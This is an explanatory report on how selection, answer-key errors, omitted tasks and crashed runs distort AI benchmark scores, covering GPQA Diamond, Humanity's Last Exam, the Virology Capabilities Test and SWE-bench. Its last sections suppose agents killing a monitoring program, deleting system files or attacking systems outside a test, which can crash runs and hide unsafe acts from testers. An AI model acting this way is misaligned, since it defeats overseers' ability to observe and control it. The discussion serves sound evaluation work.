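Data was also lost after tasks were assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI is too short, for the same reason as in METR's task ratings, and the measured benefit of AI is too small. The times with AI are also doubtful, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task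 had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this trial method as now unreliable. METR is considering shorter and possibly better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. Another option is to assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to increase selection bias in who takes part, since developers who most dislike working without AI would have even more reason to stay away.

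## GPQA Diamond and expert baselines on questions chosen by agreement

METR's human baseline leaves out failed attempts. The choice of questions can also distort a human baseline. GPQA is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, became a standard test for comparing AI systems with scientists. For Diamond, GPQA's makers selected questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not, then reported how the same experts and non-experts had scored on them.

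### How GPQA's makers wrote and selected the questions

David Rein and seven colleagues from New York University and the AI company Anthropic built GPQA for research on whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This research required questions with definite answers that a clever person outside the field could not find online.

A specialist who held or was pursuing a PhD wrote each question. A second specialist in the same field answered and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. A third specialist answered the revised version. Finally, three people with expertise in other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers. These non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

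Rein and colleagues released all the questions they collected as the extended set, and used the experts' and non-experts' answers to select two smaller sets from it. The accuracy figures below are rounded from their paper.

| Set | Questions | Rule for keeping a question | Expert accuracy | Non-expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | None | 65% | 34% |
| Main | 448 | At least one of two experts right, and at most two of three non-experts right | 72% | 30% |
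| Diamond | 198 | Both experts right, or one right and the other clearly mistaken in a way they could explain, and at most one of three non-experts right | 81% | 22% |

The gap between experts and non-experts grows from 31 percentage points on the extended set to 59 on Diamond. Part of that growth is real, because the rules remove faulty questions and ones that outsiders can look up. The rest comes from using the same answers both to select questions and to measure human accuracy. Rein and colleagues note that the human figures for the main and Diamond sets are subject to selection effects.

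The Diamond selection rule alone limits both scores. At most one non-expert in three answered each question correctly, so the non-experts' average could not exceed 33%, whatever their ability. The experts' average could not fall below 50%, because at least one of the two was right on every question. If the 81% averages both experts' original answers, one of the two was wrong on about 38% of Diamond questions.

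### How selection pushes a score below chance

Non-experts scored 22% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options, although they were skilled people with a search engine. Tempting wrong options could explain some of this, but selection alone can produce a score below chance.

Suppose three people guess at random on 640 questions. On average, the results are as follows.

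| Guessers who are right | Questions | Kept under Diamond's non-expert rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | Yes |
| One | 270 | Yes |
| Two | 90 | No |
| Three | 10 | No |

Over all 640 questions, the guessers give 480 correct answers out of 1,920, or 25%. On the 540 questions that the rule keeps, they give 270 out of 1,620, or 16.7%, because the rule has removed the questions on which they were lucky.

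The expert rule has the opposite effect. If two more guessers replace the experts, both will be right on about 40 of the 640 questions. Keeping only those 40 gives the "experts" a score of 100%, even if they know no science.

The same calculation works for people who know something. Let p be each non-expert's chance of a right answer, equal for all questions and independent of what the others answer. The probability that none of the three is right is (1 − p)³, and the probability that exactly one is right is 3p(1 − p)². On questions with one right answer the panel's score is one third, so its average on the kept questions is

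p(1 − p)² / [(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²] = p / (1 + 2p)

With p at 34%, the non-experts' accuracy on the extended set, this gives 20%. So selection alone could account for the fall from 34% to 22%, even if Diamond questions were no harder for non-experts than the rest. The Diamond questions probably are harder, so the formula can't separate the effects of luck and difficulty exactly. But because selection alone can lower the score this much, 22% is not evidence that the non-experts did worse than guessing.

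### Fresh experts on the same questions

Having new people answer the selected questions fixes this. Their answers did not affect which questions were kept, so they are as likely to be lucky on a kept question as on any other. In the example, a new guesser would score 25% both on the 540 questions kept by the non-expert rule and on the 40 questions where the "experts" scored 100%.

A score from new answerers is an unbiased measure of how well people like them do on Diamond's questions, so it is the figure to compare with a model's score. The questions are still not representative of science in general, since they were chosen partly because outsiders fail them.

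OpenAI collected a baseline of this sort in 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the model o1, reported that OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 had beaten them. A news article reposted by Human Progress puts the experts' score at just under 70%, about 11 points below the original 81%. Removing the selection effect should produce roughly this result. Experts as good as the original ones should score above 65%, because the rule removed many questions with wrong or unclear answers, and below 81%, because their own lucky answers did not influence which questions were kept. However, the new experts were different people, and OpenAI described them only as having PhDs. Less time or weaker incentives could also have lowered their score.

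o1 scored 77.3% with a single answer per question, above the fresh expert baseline of 70% but below the original one of 81%. OpenAI's claim that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond therefore holds only against the fresh baseline. The fresh baseline is the better comparison, so the selection effect in the original would have made o1 look weaker than it was.

The baselines are easy to confuse. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, the documentation for a software version of the test, lists a human expert baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the GPQA paper, although the number matches the score of the experts OpenAI recruited. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes the 65% and 34% scores to the 448-question main set, but they are from the extended set.

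The difference no longer matters for the newest models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. At this level, errors in the answer key are a bigger concern than the human baseline. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, part of the gap between two models that both score above 92% may reflect which one matches more of the key's wrong answers.

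### Why disputed questions make a poor answer key

Discarding GPQA questions on which experts disagreed was reasonable, because when an expert's answer differs from the question writer's, either the expert made a mistake or the question is faulty. A review of all the experts' explanations found that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described making a clear mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate on the extended set from 65% to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions could then have a wrong or ambiguous answer, although some of the remaining disagreements were probably also experts' errors.

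A test with that many faults still works for weak models. A model that improves from 30% to 50% has very likely learned some science. Scores near 74% are hard to interpret because a model that knew every correct answer might score no higher. Gains beyond that point could come from predicting the question writers' mistakes. Discarding disputed questions raises that limit, so the test can still distinguish between strong models.

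An expert can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reason, so agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct. More checking would help, but it is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time. A low-cost partial solution to the baseline problem would be to select questions using one expert's answers and report only the other expert's accuracy. This would halve the evidence for choosing questions, so more faulty ones would get through.

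### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, required that leading AI models fail each question, rather than that experts agree on its answer. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question is marked as a failure. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. If they match the wrong key on only 10% of the faulty questions, 45 of those remain, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 19%.

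In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for biology, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that directly conflicted with published research. The organisers then ran their own checks, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports expert disagreement of 15.4% over the whole exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many reviewers must object before an answer counts as disputed.

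In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question and its answer, several AI models attempted it repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. They judged 668 questions sound without changes and corrected another 1,143. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect scoring. They could not settle the remaining 689.

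The corrections raised every model's score. The results below are for text-only questions, and the two right-hand columns cover only those whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
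| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These four models stayed in the same order on the full exam, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The original key had made all the models look less capable than they were, some more than others.

The improvement may be overstated because the audit partly relied on AI models. If the team was more likely to examine a question closely when models disagreed with its key, the original scores on the changed questions are low partly because of how the team found those questions. If the experts tended to settle on answers that several models had given, that would also inflate the corrected scores. Human experts made the decisions, which limits this risk, but a stricter test would have experts correct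 the key without seeing any model's answers.

Dropping the 689 unsettled questions would introduce a new bias, because they are concentrated in certain subjects. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers were unsure about roughly 67% to 77% of the problem statements in physics, engineering, the humanities and some smaller fields. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they found more than 92% of the statements valid. A clean subset would therefore lean towards mathematics and biology, and a model's score could change with the mix of subjects. Zhai and colleagues kept the unsettled questions in the release, labelled with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

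### The expert baseline of the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Evaluators use it more directly in safety work, to judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The human baseline matters because "better than most virologists" is easier to act on than a percentage score.

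SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it built the test. Virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. After these steps, 322 questions remained.

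So far this resembles GPQA, except in who supplied the baseline. SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the virologists had not written or reviewed any of the questions they answered. They averaged 22.1%. Their answers were not used to choose the questions, so this baseline avoids the circularity in the Diamond figures.

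The score looks low partly because of how the questions are marked. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question has 4 to 10 statements and that the answerer must identify every correct one. Someone marking statements true or false at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right less than one time in a thousand. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI language models and colleagues. Excluding colleagues gives a clean measure of individual knowledge, but virologists normally ask one another for help when an experiment fails.

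Zhang and colleagues also collected new answers from novices. The novices scored 5.1% with ordinary web access and 27.7% with help from AI models, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The 5.1% is low because the makers had removed questions that outsiders could look up, but reused answers do not lower it as they do the 22% on Diamond.

Even without circularity, the filter limits the comparison to problems that are hard to look up, rather than virology as a whole. It removed questions that web searches could solve. Virologists would probably have done well on those too, which would have raised their score on all 500-odd questions above 22%. Models would probably have scored higher as well, so the effect on the gap between them is unclear. SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. The 94% is the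 sounder comparison, since o3's 43.8% and the virologists' 22.1% cover different sets of questions.

The answer key raises a more serious doubt. Each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, yet individual virologists matched it less than a quarter of the time in their own specialities. SecureBio interprets this to mean that models have absorbed the field's collective view better than any one expert has. Some of the answers may also be debatable, and SecureBio noticed a few that models consistently disagreed with. Correcting such answers would change both the experts' scores and the models', and nobody can tell in advance which would gain more.

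The baseline also depends on the version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, uses a 279-question version and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people supplied a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. For GPQA Diamond, a developer would also need to state whether those people's answers were used to choose the questions.

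## SWE-bench Verified and the tasks left out of its scores

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real software bugs. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, is a filtered subset like GPQA Diamond. Reviewers removed most of the original tasks because they judged them unfair. Some developers then left out further tasks that would not run on their computers, and some scoring methods leave out attempts in which a model produced nothing. The baseline is usually a rival model's score or an earlier score, and both depend on which tasks and attempts the evaluators counted.

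### What a task asks for

People who find a fault in open-source software often report it as an "issue" on GitHub, a website that hosts code. A developer then proposes a change that fixes it, usually with tests that confirm the fix. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks made from such resolved issues in 12 projects written in Python. According to a breakdown by the programmer Simon Willison, 850 of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

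The model receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The harness then runs two groups of tests that are hidden from the model. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

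OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks without human help as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. If a test understated this ability, OpenAI could assign a model too low a risk level. In early 2025, OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Medium for autonomy, though SWE-bench was only one of several tests it used for that category.

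OpenAI had found that some tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is no longer used, in exactly the words the developers agreed on in a later discussion. A model that sees only the report would have to guess the wording.

### How reviewers chose the 500 tasks

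OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience and tested them on 50 tasks that its own engineers had already labelled. The developers reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, with three people reviewing each task separately. Every reviewer rated two faults from 0 to 3: an issue that was too vague, and tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take a developer and could report any other serious fault.

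For each fault, OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. Since the first two percentages add up to 99.4%, at least 31% of all tasks must have been flagged for both vagueness and unfair tests.

Removing a task after a single objection catches more faulty tasks than a majority rule would, but it also discards more sound ones. Suppose each of three independent reviewers notices a real fault 60% of the time and objects to a sound task 10% of the time. The one-objection rule would remove 94% of faulty tasks and 27% of sound ones, while a majority rule would remove 65% of faulty tasks and 3% of sound ones. OpenAI accepted the loss of sound tasks because it wanted to be confident in the ones that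 remained.

About 539 of the 1,699 tasks remained after filtering. To get a set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks rated as taking more than an hour and chose the rest at random from the shorter ones.

### Broken tasks and hard tasks

The best open-source system using OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The model was the same, so comparing a new model's score on Verified with an older model's score on the original would overstate progress.

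The rise has two possible causes. The filter removed tasks that no model could pass, and it may also have removed sound but hard tasks. OpenAI's percentages allow a rough estimate of how the filter affected long and short tasks.

| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks reviewed | Tasks that passed review | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | about 1,322 | about 494 | 63% |
| Over an hour | about 377 | 45 | 88% |

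The filter removed long tasks at a much higher rate than short ones, and their share fell from 22% of the original to 9% of Verified. Long tasks may be faulty more often, because a large change tends to come with more tests, some of which check details that aren't in the issue. Reviewers may also have been more likely to object to tasks they found hard to follow.

This shift explains only a small part of the rise. Suppose no task was broken and GPT-4o solved none of the long ones. It would have needed to solve 20.6% of the short tasks to score 16% on the original. Short tasks make up 91% of Verified, so at the same rate it would have scored 18.7% there. The loss of long tasks can therefore account for at most 2.7 points of the 17.2-point rise. A shift among the short tasks towards those that take under 15 minutes could account for some more.

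OpenAI tested whether the filter had only changed the mix of easy and hard tasks. It sorted tasks into four bands by estimated time and compared the average score of several GPT-4o systems within each band. If it had, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier selection meant to be easier. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that the filter had mainly removed impossible tasks.

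The analysis supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because the tasks removed from a band may have been harder than the ones that stayed. Reviewers estimated how long each task would take assuming it had no faults, so a vaguely worded issue could be rated at 30 minutes even if a developer would first spend two hours working out what the user meant. Interpreting vague requests is part of a programmer's job, and Verified mostly leaves it out. But a programmer can usually ask the user a question, which SWE-bench doesn't allow.

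The weighted-average formula for the full rate gives a rough estimate of how many sound tasks the filter discarded. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the kept tasks, which were 31.7% of the total, and this accounts for 10.5 points of its overall 16%. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed tasks, so it solved about 8% of those. If GPT-4o never solved broken tasks, and the sound tasks that were removed were as easy as the kept ones, about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound. The share would be larger if those sound tasks were harder than the kept ones, and smaller if GPT-4o sometimes passed unfair tests by luck. OpenAI described its filtering as probably "overzealous".

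### Tasks that would not run

Each task needs an old version of a project and the other software that version relied on, and some of these combinations are hard to set up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on Verified, which omits 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on OpenAI's computers. It also reports a score of 52.1% with those tasks counted as failures.

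OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 and lists the same 23 omitted tasks, but gives no score for all 500 tasks. Counting the omitted tasks as failures lowers GPT-5's score to 71.5% (74.9% × 477/500).

Two days earlier, Anthropic had released a competing model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks and notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477.

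| Model | Tasks scored | Reported score | Missing tasks counted as failures | Missing tasks counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

GPT-5 leads Anthropic's model by 0.4 points on the reported scores but trails by 3.0 points if the missing tasks count as failures. Anthropic's score falls between the scores GPT-5 would have if it had failed all the missing tasks and if it had solved them all, so the published figures are not enough to determine which model solved more of the benchmark. To match Anthropic's score, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks, or two thirds. That is below its success rate on the other tasks, so a narrow lead for GPT-5 is plausible if the missing tasks are of ordinary difficulty. But 0.4 points is only two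 tasks in 500, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Counting the 23 tasks as failures is too harsh an estimate of what GPT-5 can do. OpenAI excluded them because the known correct solutions did not reliably pass on its systems, and GPT-5's performance did not affect the choice. OpenAI describes the remaining 477 as a fixed subset checked on its own infrastructure. Comparisons among OpenAI's models are therefore fair, since the same tasks are missing for each. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable, because the excluded tasks do work elsewhere. The fairest solution would be for both companies to publish results for each task, so that anyone could score the two models on the same 477.

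The missing tasks are also unrepresentative. Seven of the 23 come from the plotting library Matplotlib, which supplies only 8% of the original SWE-bench, and two come from Django, which supplies 37%. Leaving them out would favor a model that is unusually bad at plotting code and hurt one that is unusually good at it.

Other evaluators have dropped different tasks. The research group Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of the results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, for reasons such as tests that need internet access. According to the page, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 in later releases.

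Epoch AI also measured how omitting the 16 tasks affects scores. On a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9%, and without the 16 it would have scored 59.8%. It must have solved about 10 of the 16, close to its success rate on the other tasks. The omission would add at most 3.2 points to a model's score, if the model solved every other task and none of these. Epoch AI considers an effect near that size very unlikely, because 11 of the 16 tasks had each been solved in at least one run on the leaderboard.

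OpenAI's omission of tasks probably had a similarly small effect, and other differences between evaluations matter more. GPT-5 scored 69.0% when Vals AI ran it on all 500 tasks with a simple harness that let it use only typed commands. That is below the lower bound of 71.5%, so the choice of harness must also have mattered.

### Empty patches

Sometimes a system finishes a task, or runs out of time or money, without submitting a patch (a change to the code). In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) compared two public sets of results on Verified that used the same version of GPT-4o but different scaffolds, the programs that pass the task to the model and let it read and edit files. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4.

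Agentless leads by 15.6 points if empty patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out. The two gaps also show roughly how many tasks each system solved. A gap of 15.6 points over 500 tasks is 78 tasks. If SWE-agent solved s tasks, Agentless solved s + 78, and the second gap requires

(s + 78)/496 − s/450 = 0.133

This gives s of about 118. Because the published gap is rounded, any whole number from 116 to 120 fits, with 194 to 198 for Agentless. The lowest pair gives these scores:

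| System | Solved | Out of all 500 tasks | Out of submitted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 194 | 38.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% |
| SWE-agent | 116 | 23.2% | 116/450 = 25.8% |
| Gap | 78 | 15.6 points | 13.3 points |

Leaving out empty patches raises SWE-agent's score by 2.6 points and Agentless's by 0.3, which narrows the gap between them by 2.3 points but doesn't change their order. The rule could reverse the order of two systems with closer scores, and it would favor the one that produced empty patches more often.

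Nobody knows whether GPT-5 would have solved OpenAI's 23 missing tasks, which wouldn't run, but an empty patch is certain to fail because every task includes tests that fail on the unchanged code. Unless a fault in the evaluator's own equipment cut these attempts short, leaving them out discards known failures and produces a survivor denominator, which counts only the attempts that produced a patch.

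The score over submitted patches measures how often a patch is right when the system offers one. That is useful to a programmer who has to review the patches, but it is a poor measure of what the system can do alone, because a system can raise its score by submitting only easy fixes. A system that submitted 100 patches and got 60 right would score 60%, although it had solved only 12% of the 500 tasks.

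### Faults that remained after filtering

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tasks caused many of the remaining failures, and models had been trained on some of the answers.

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

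In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the issue. In one case, a developer had fixed three faults in a mathematics library with a single change. The task describes only the third fault, but its tests cover all three. The other 7 tasks had various problems.

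Three reviewers had approved each task in 2024, and any one of them could have removed it. Partly because of that review, Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, even if all the unaudited tasks were sound. The 2024 reviewers had to predict which correct solutions a test might reject, which is harder than examining solutions it has already rejected.

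Auditing only the tasks that a model fails biases the audit toward faults that make scores too low. It misses tests that are too weak, since models pass those. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that systems could pass 5.2% of the tasks in Verified without a correct patch. Correcting for this changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard. A risk assessment needs to check both failed and passed tasks, because either kind of fault misstates how capable a model is.

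OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test material. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to this because its issues and their fixes are public. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the issue did not name, but the model's written reasoning included the setting, which comes from a later version of Django.

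OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to draw them out of another model. It tried this on GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash returned the developer's exact change when given only a task's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

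If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the top score as 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5 on September 1, 2026. Claude Opus 5 therefore failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

One explanation is that the models remember the published fixes. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, including what they would have named a function. The reviewers may also have been too strict, since o3 had solved some of the audited tasks in some of its 64 attempts. A score of 97.0% is consistent with all three explanations. Filtering out all 82 tasks would not help distinguish between them, because Claude Opus 5 would still score between 96.4% and 100%.

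### What replaced it

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in much the same way from changes to existing software. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its 731 public tasks in four programming languages. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

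The recommendation did not last. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated check of the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

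This audit also looked for weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The 445 tasks that the first check cleared got no such review, so they may include more broken tasks. The engineers may also have judged too many tasks broken, since they knew that every task they saw was already under suspicion, although they had to form a view before reading the automated analysis.

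Even on the agents' lower count, only 531 of the 731 tasks (72.6%) have no known faults. The best score is 80.3%, so the model that earned it passed at least 56 tasks with known faults. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another public benchmark. It called for experienced developers to write new tests for the purpose.

The risk assessments that led to Verified have also changed. By the time OpenAI released o3, it had a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracks "AI Self-improvement" and no longer has a category for model autonomy. The contents page of its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists two tests under that heading, Monorepo-Bench and MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 still includes a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of whether a model could carry out AI research. Any such subset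 has few tasks to draw on, because only 45 of the tasks left after OpenAI's review were expected to take a developer more than an hour.

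## Agent runs that crash or do not finish

An empty patch on SWE-bench is a known failure, but a run that stops halfway is harder to score. The agent might have been on its way to solving the task, stuck, or unable to continue because it had broken its own machine. Some harnesses exclude these runs and others score them as zero, and the published figure rarely shows which method was used.

### How a run ends without a score

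An agent usually works inside a container, an isolated software environment that acts like a separate computer. The harness passes messages between the container and the model, which often runs on another company's servers (the provider's). A run can end early if any of these parts fails or if it reaches the testers' limits on time or cost.

| How the run ends | What happens | How the agent can contribute |
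|---|---|---|
| Container failure | The environment runs out of memory or disk space, or stops responding | It starts a huge computation or deletes files the system needs |
| Provider error | The provider's servers reject a request or do not answer | It sends many requests, or writes something that a content filter blocks |
| Timeout | The run reaches its time limit | It waits on a slow program or keeps trying new approaches |
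| Spent token budget | The model has processed as much text as the testers allow | It works at length or reads very large files |
| Operator stop | A person or a cost control ends the run | It has become expensive, or somebody has seen it do something alarming |

Some runs end early for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an outage at a provider. Even random faults remove more long runs than short ones. If a run has a 1% chance of a fault each hour, testers lose 1% of one-hour runs and 33% of 40-hour runs. The length of a run often depends on how well the agent is doing, so random faults can still remove some results more often than others.

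How dropping broken runs changes the score depends on whether successful or failed runs tend to be longer. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public records from MAESTRO, which compares teams of AI agents, and found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586. If faults occurred in proportion to tokens used, a typical failed run would be nearly seven times as exposed to them as a typical successful one, so dropping the broken runs would raise the success rate. The reverse could easily happen in a hacking test, where an agent that sees no way into a network may give up within an hour while one that is making progress works for two days. Faults would then mostly remove runs that were going to succeed, and the agent would look less dangerous than it is.

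Runs that the agent itself breaks are a bigger problem for a safety test. An agent told to free disk space may delete files that the container needs, so its destructive behaviour directly causes the container to fail. If a person stops a run because the agent has started to attack a system outside the test, that run has no final score, although it may contain the most important finding of the evaluation.

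### How crashes change a comparison

Suppose agents E and F attempt the same 100 tasks and each solves 40. Of the 60 tasks each fails to solve, E crashes on 20 and F on 4. If the harness leaves out the crashed runs, E scores 40 out of 80, or 50.0%, and F scores 40 out of 96, or 41.7%. Over all 100 tasks, both score 40%.

Whether 40% is a fair score for E depends on why it crashed. If E keeps using up the container's memory, the crashes are E's own failures, and 40% is right. If a faulty server caused all 20 crashes, E would have scored between 40% (solving none of the crashed tasks) and 60% (solving all of them) on working machines. The best estimate is 50% if the crashed tasks were no harder than the rest. For F, the range is 40% to 44%.

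Suppose the testers also use the same runs to measure an unsafe act that can crash the container, such as killing a monitoring program. Each agent kills the monitor in 24 runs. This crashes 20 of E's runs and 4 of F's, and nothing else causes a crash.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 |
| Runs crashed | 20 | 4 |
| Success rate, crashed runs left out | 50.0% | 41.7% |
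| Success rate, crashed runs counted as zero | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Unsafe rate, crashed runs left out | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| Unsafe rate, crashed runs counted as zero | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Unsafe rate, crashed runs inspected | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Leaving out the crashed runs makes E look more capable than F and about four times as safe, though the two are equal on both measures. Counting crashes as zeros corrects the success rate but makes the unsafe rate slightly less accurate, because it treats each crash as a run in which nothing unsafe happened. Testers can get the unsafe rate right only by reading what remains of the crashed transcripts or by keeping a log outside the container, where the agent can't destroy it.

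### An audit of 50 code repositories

Masters and colleagues examined how existing software handles these cases. In April 2026 they copied 50 public code repositories, each at a single version, and read the code that deals with crashes, timeouts, unreadable answers and other events that can change a score. They accepted a claim about a repository only if specific lines of its code showed the behaviour.

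To qualify, a repository had to have been updated within the past year and had to compute, itself, a number that a published paper would cite. Popularity was not a criterion, and the repositories range from about 160 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) to more than 40,000. Fifteen of the 50 are frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning, and 13 are general evaluation tools or leaderboards. Another 8 belong to the SWE-bench family, 8 test agents on websites, phones, machine learning or science, and 6 cover tool use and related agent tasks.

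The team chose repositories by hand within these groups, so the results do not estimate how common a fault is across all evaluation software. It left out OpenHands, a well-known coding agent, because the code that scores it is in a separate repository, and Online-Mind2Web, which repeatedly failed to download. The team reported both exclusions.

Each repository received a severity score from 0 to 3.

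| Score | What the code does | Entries |
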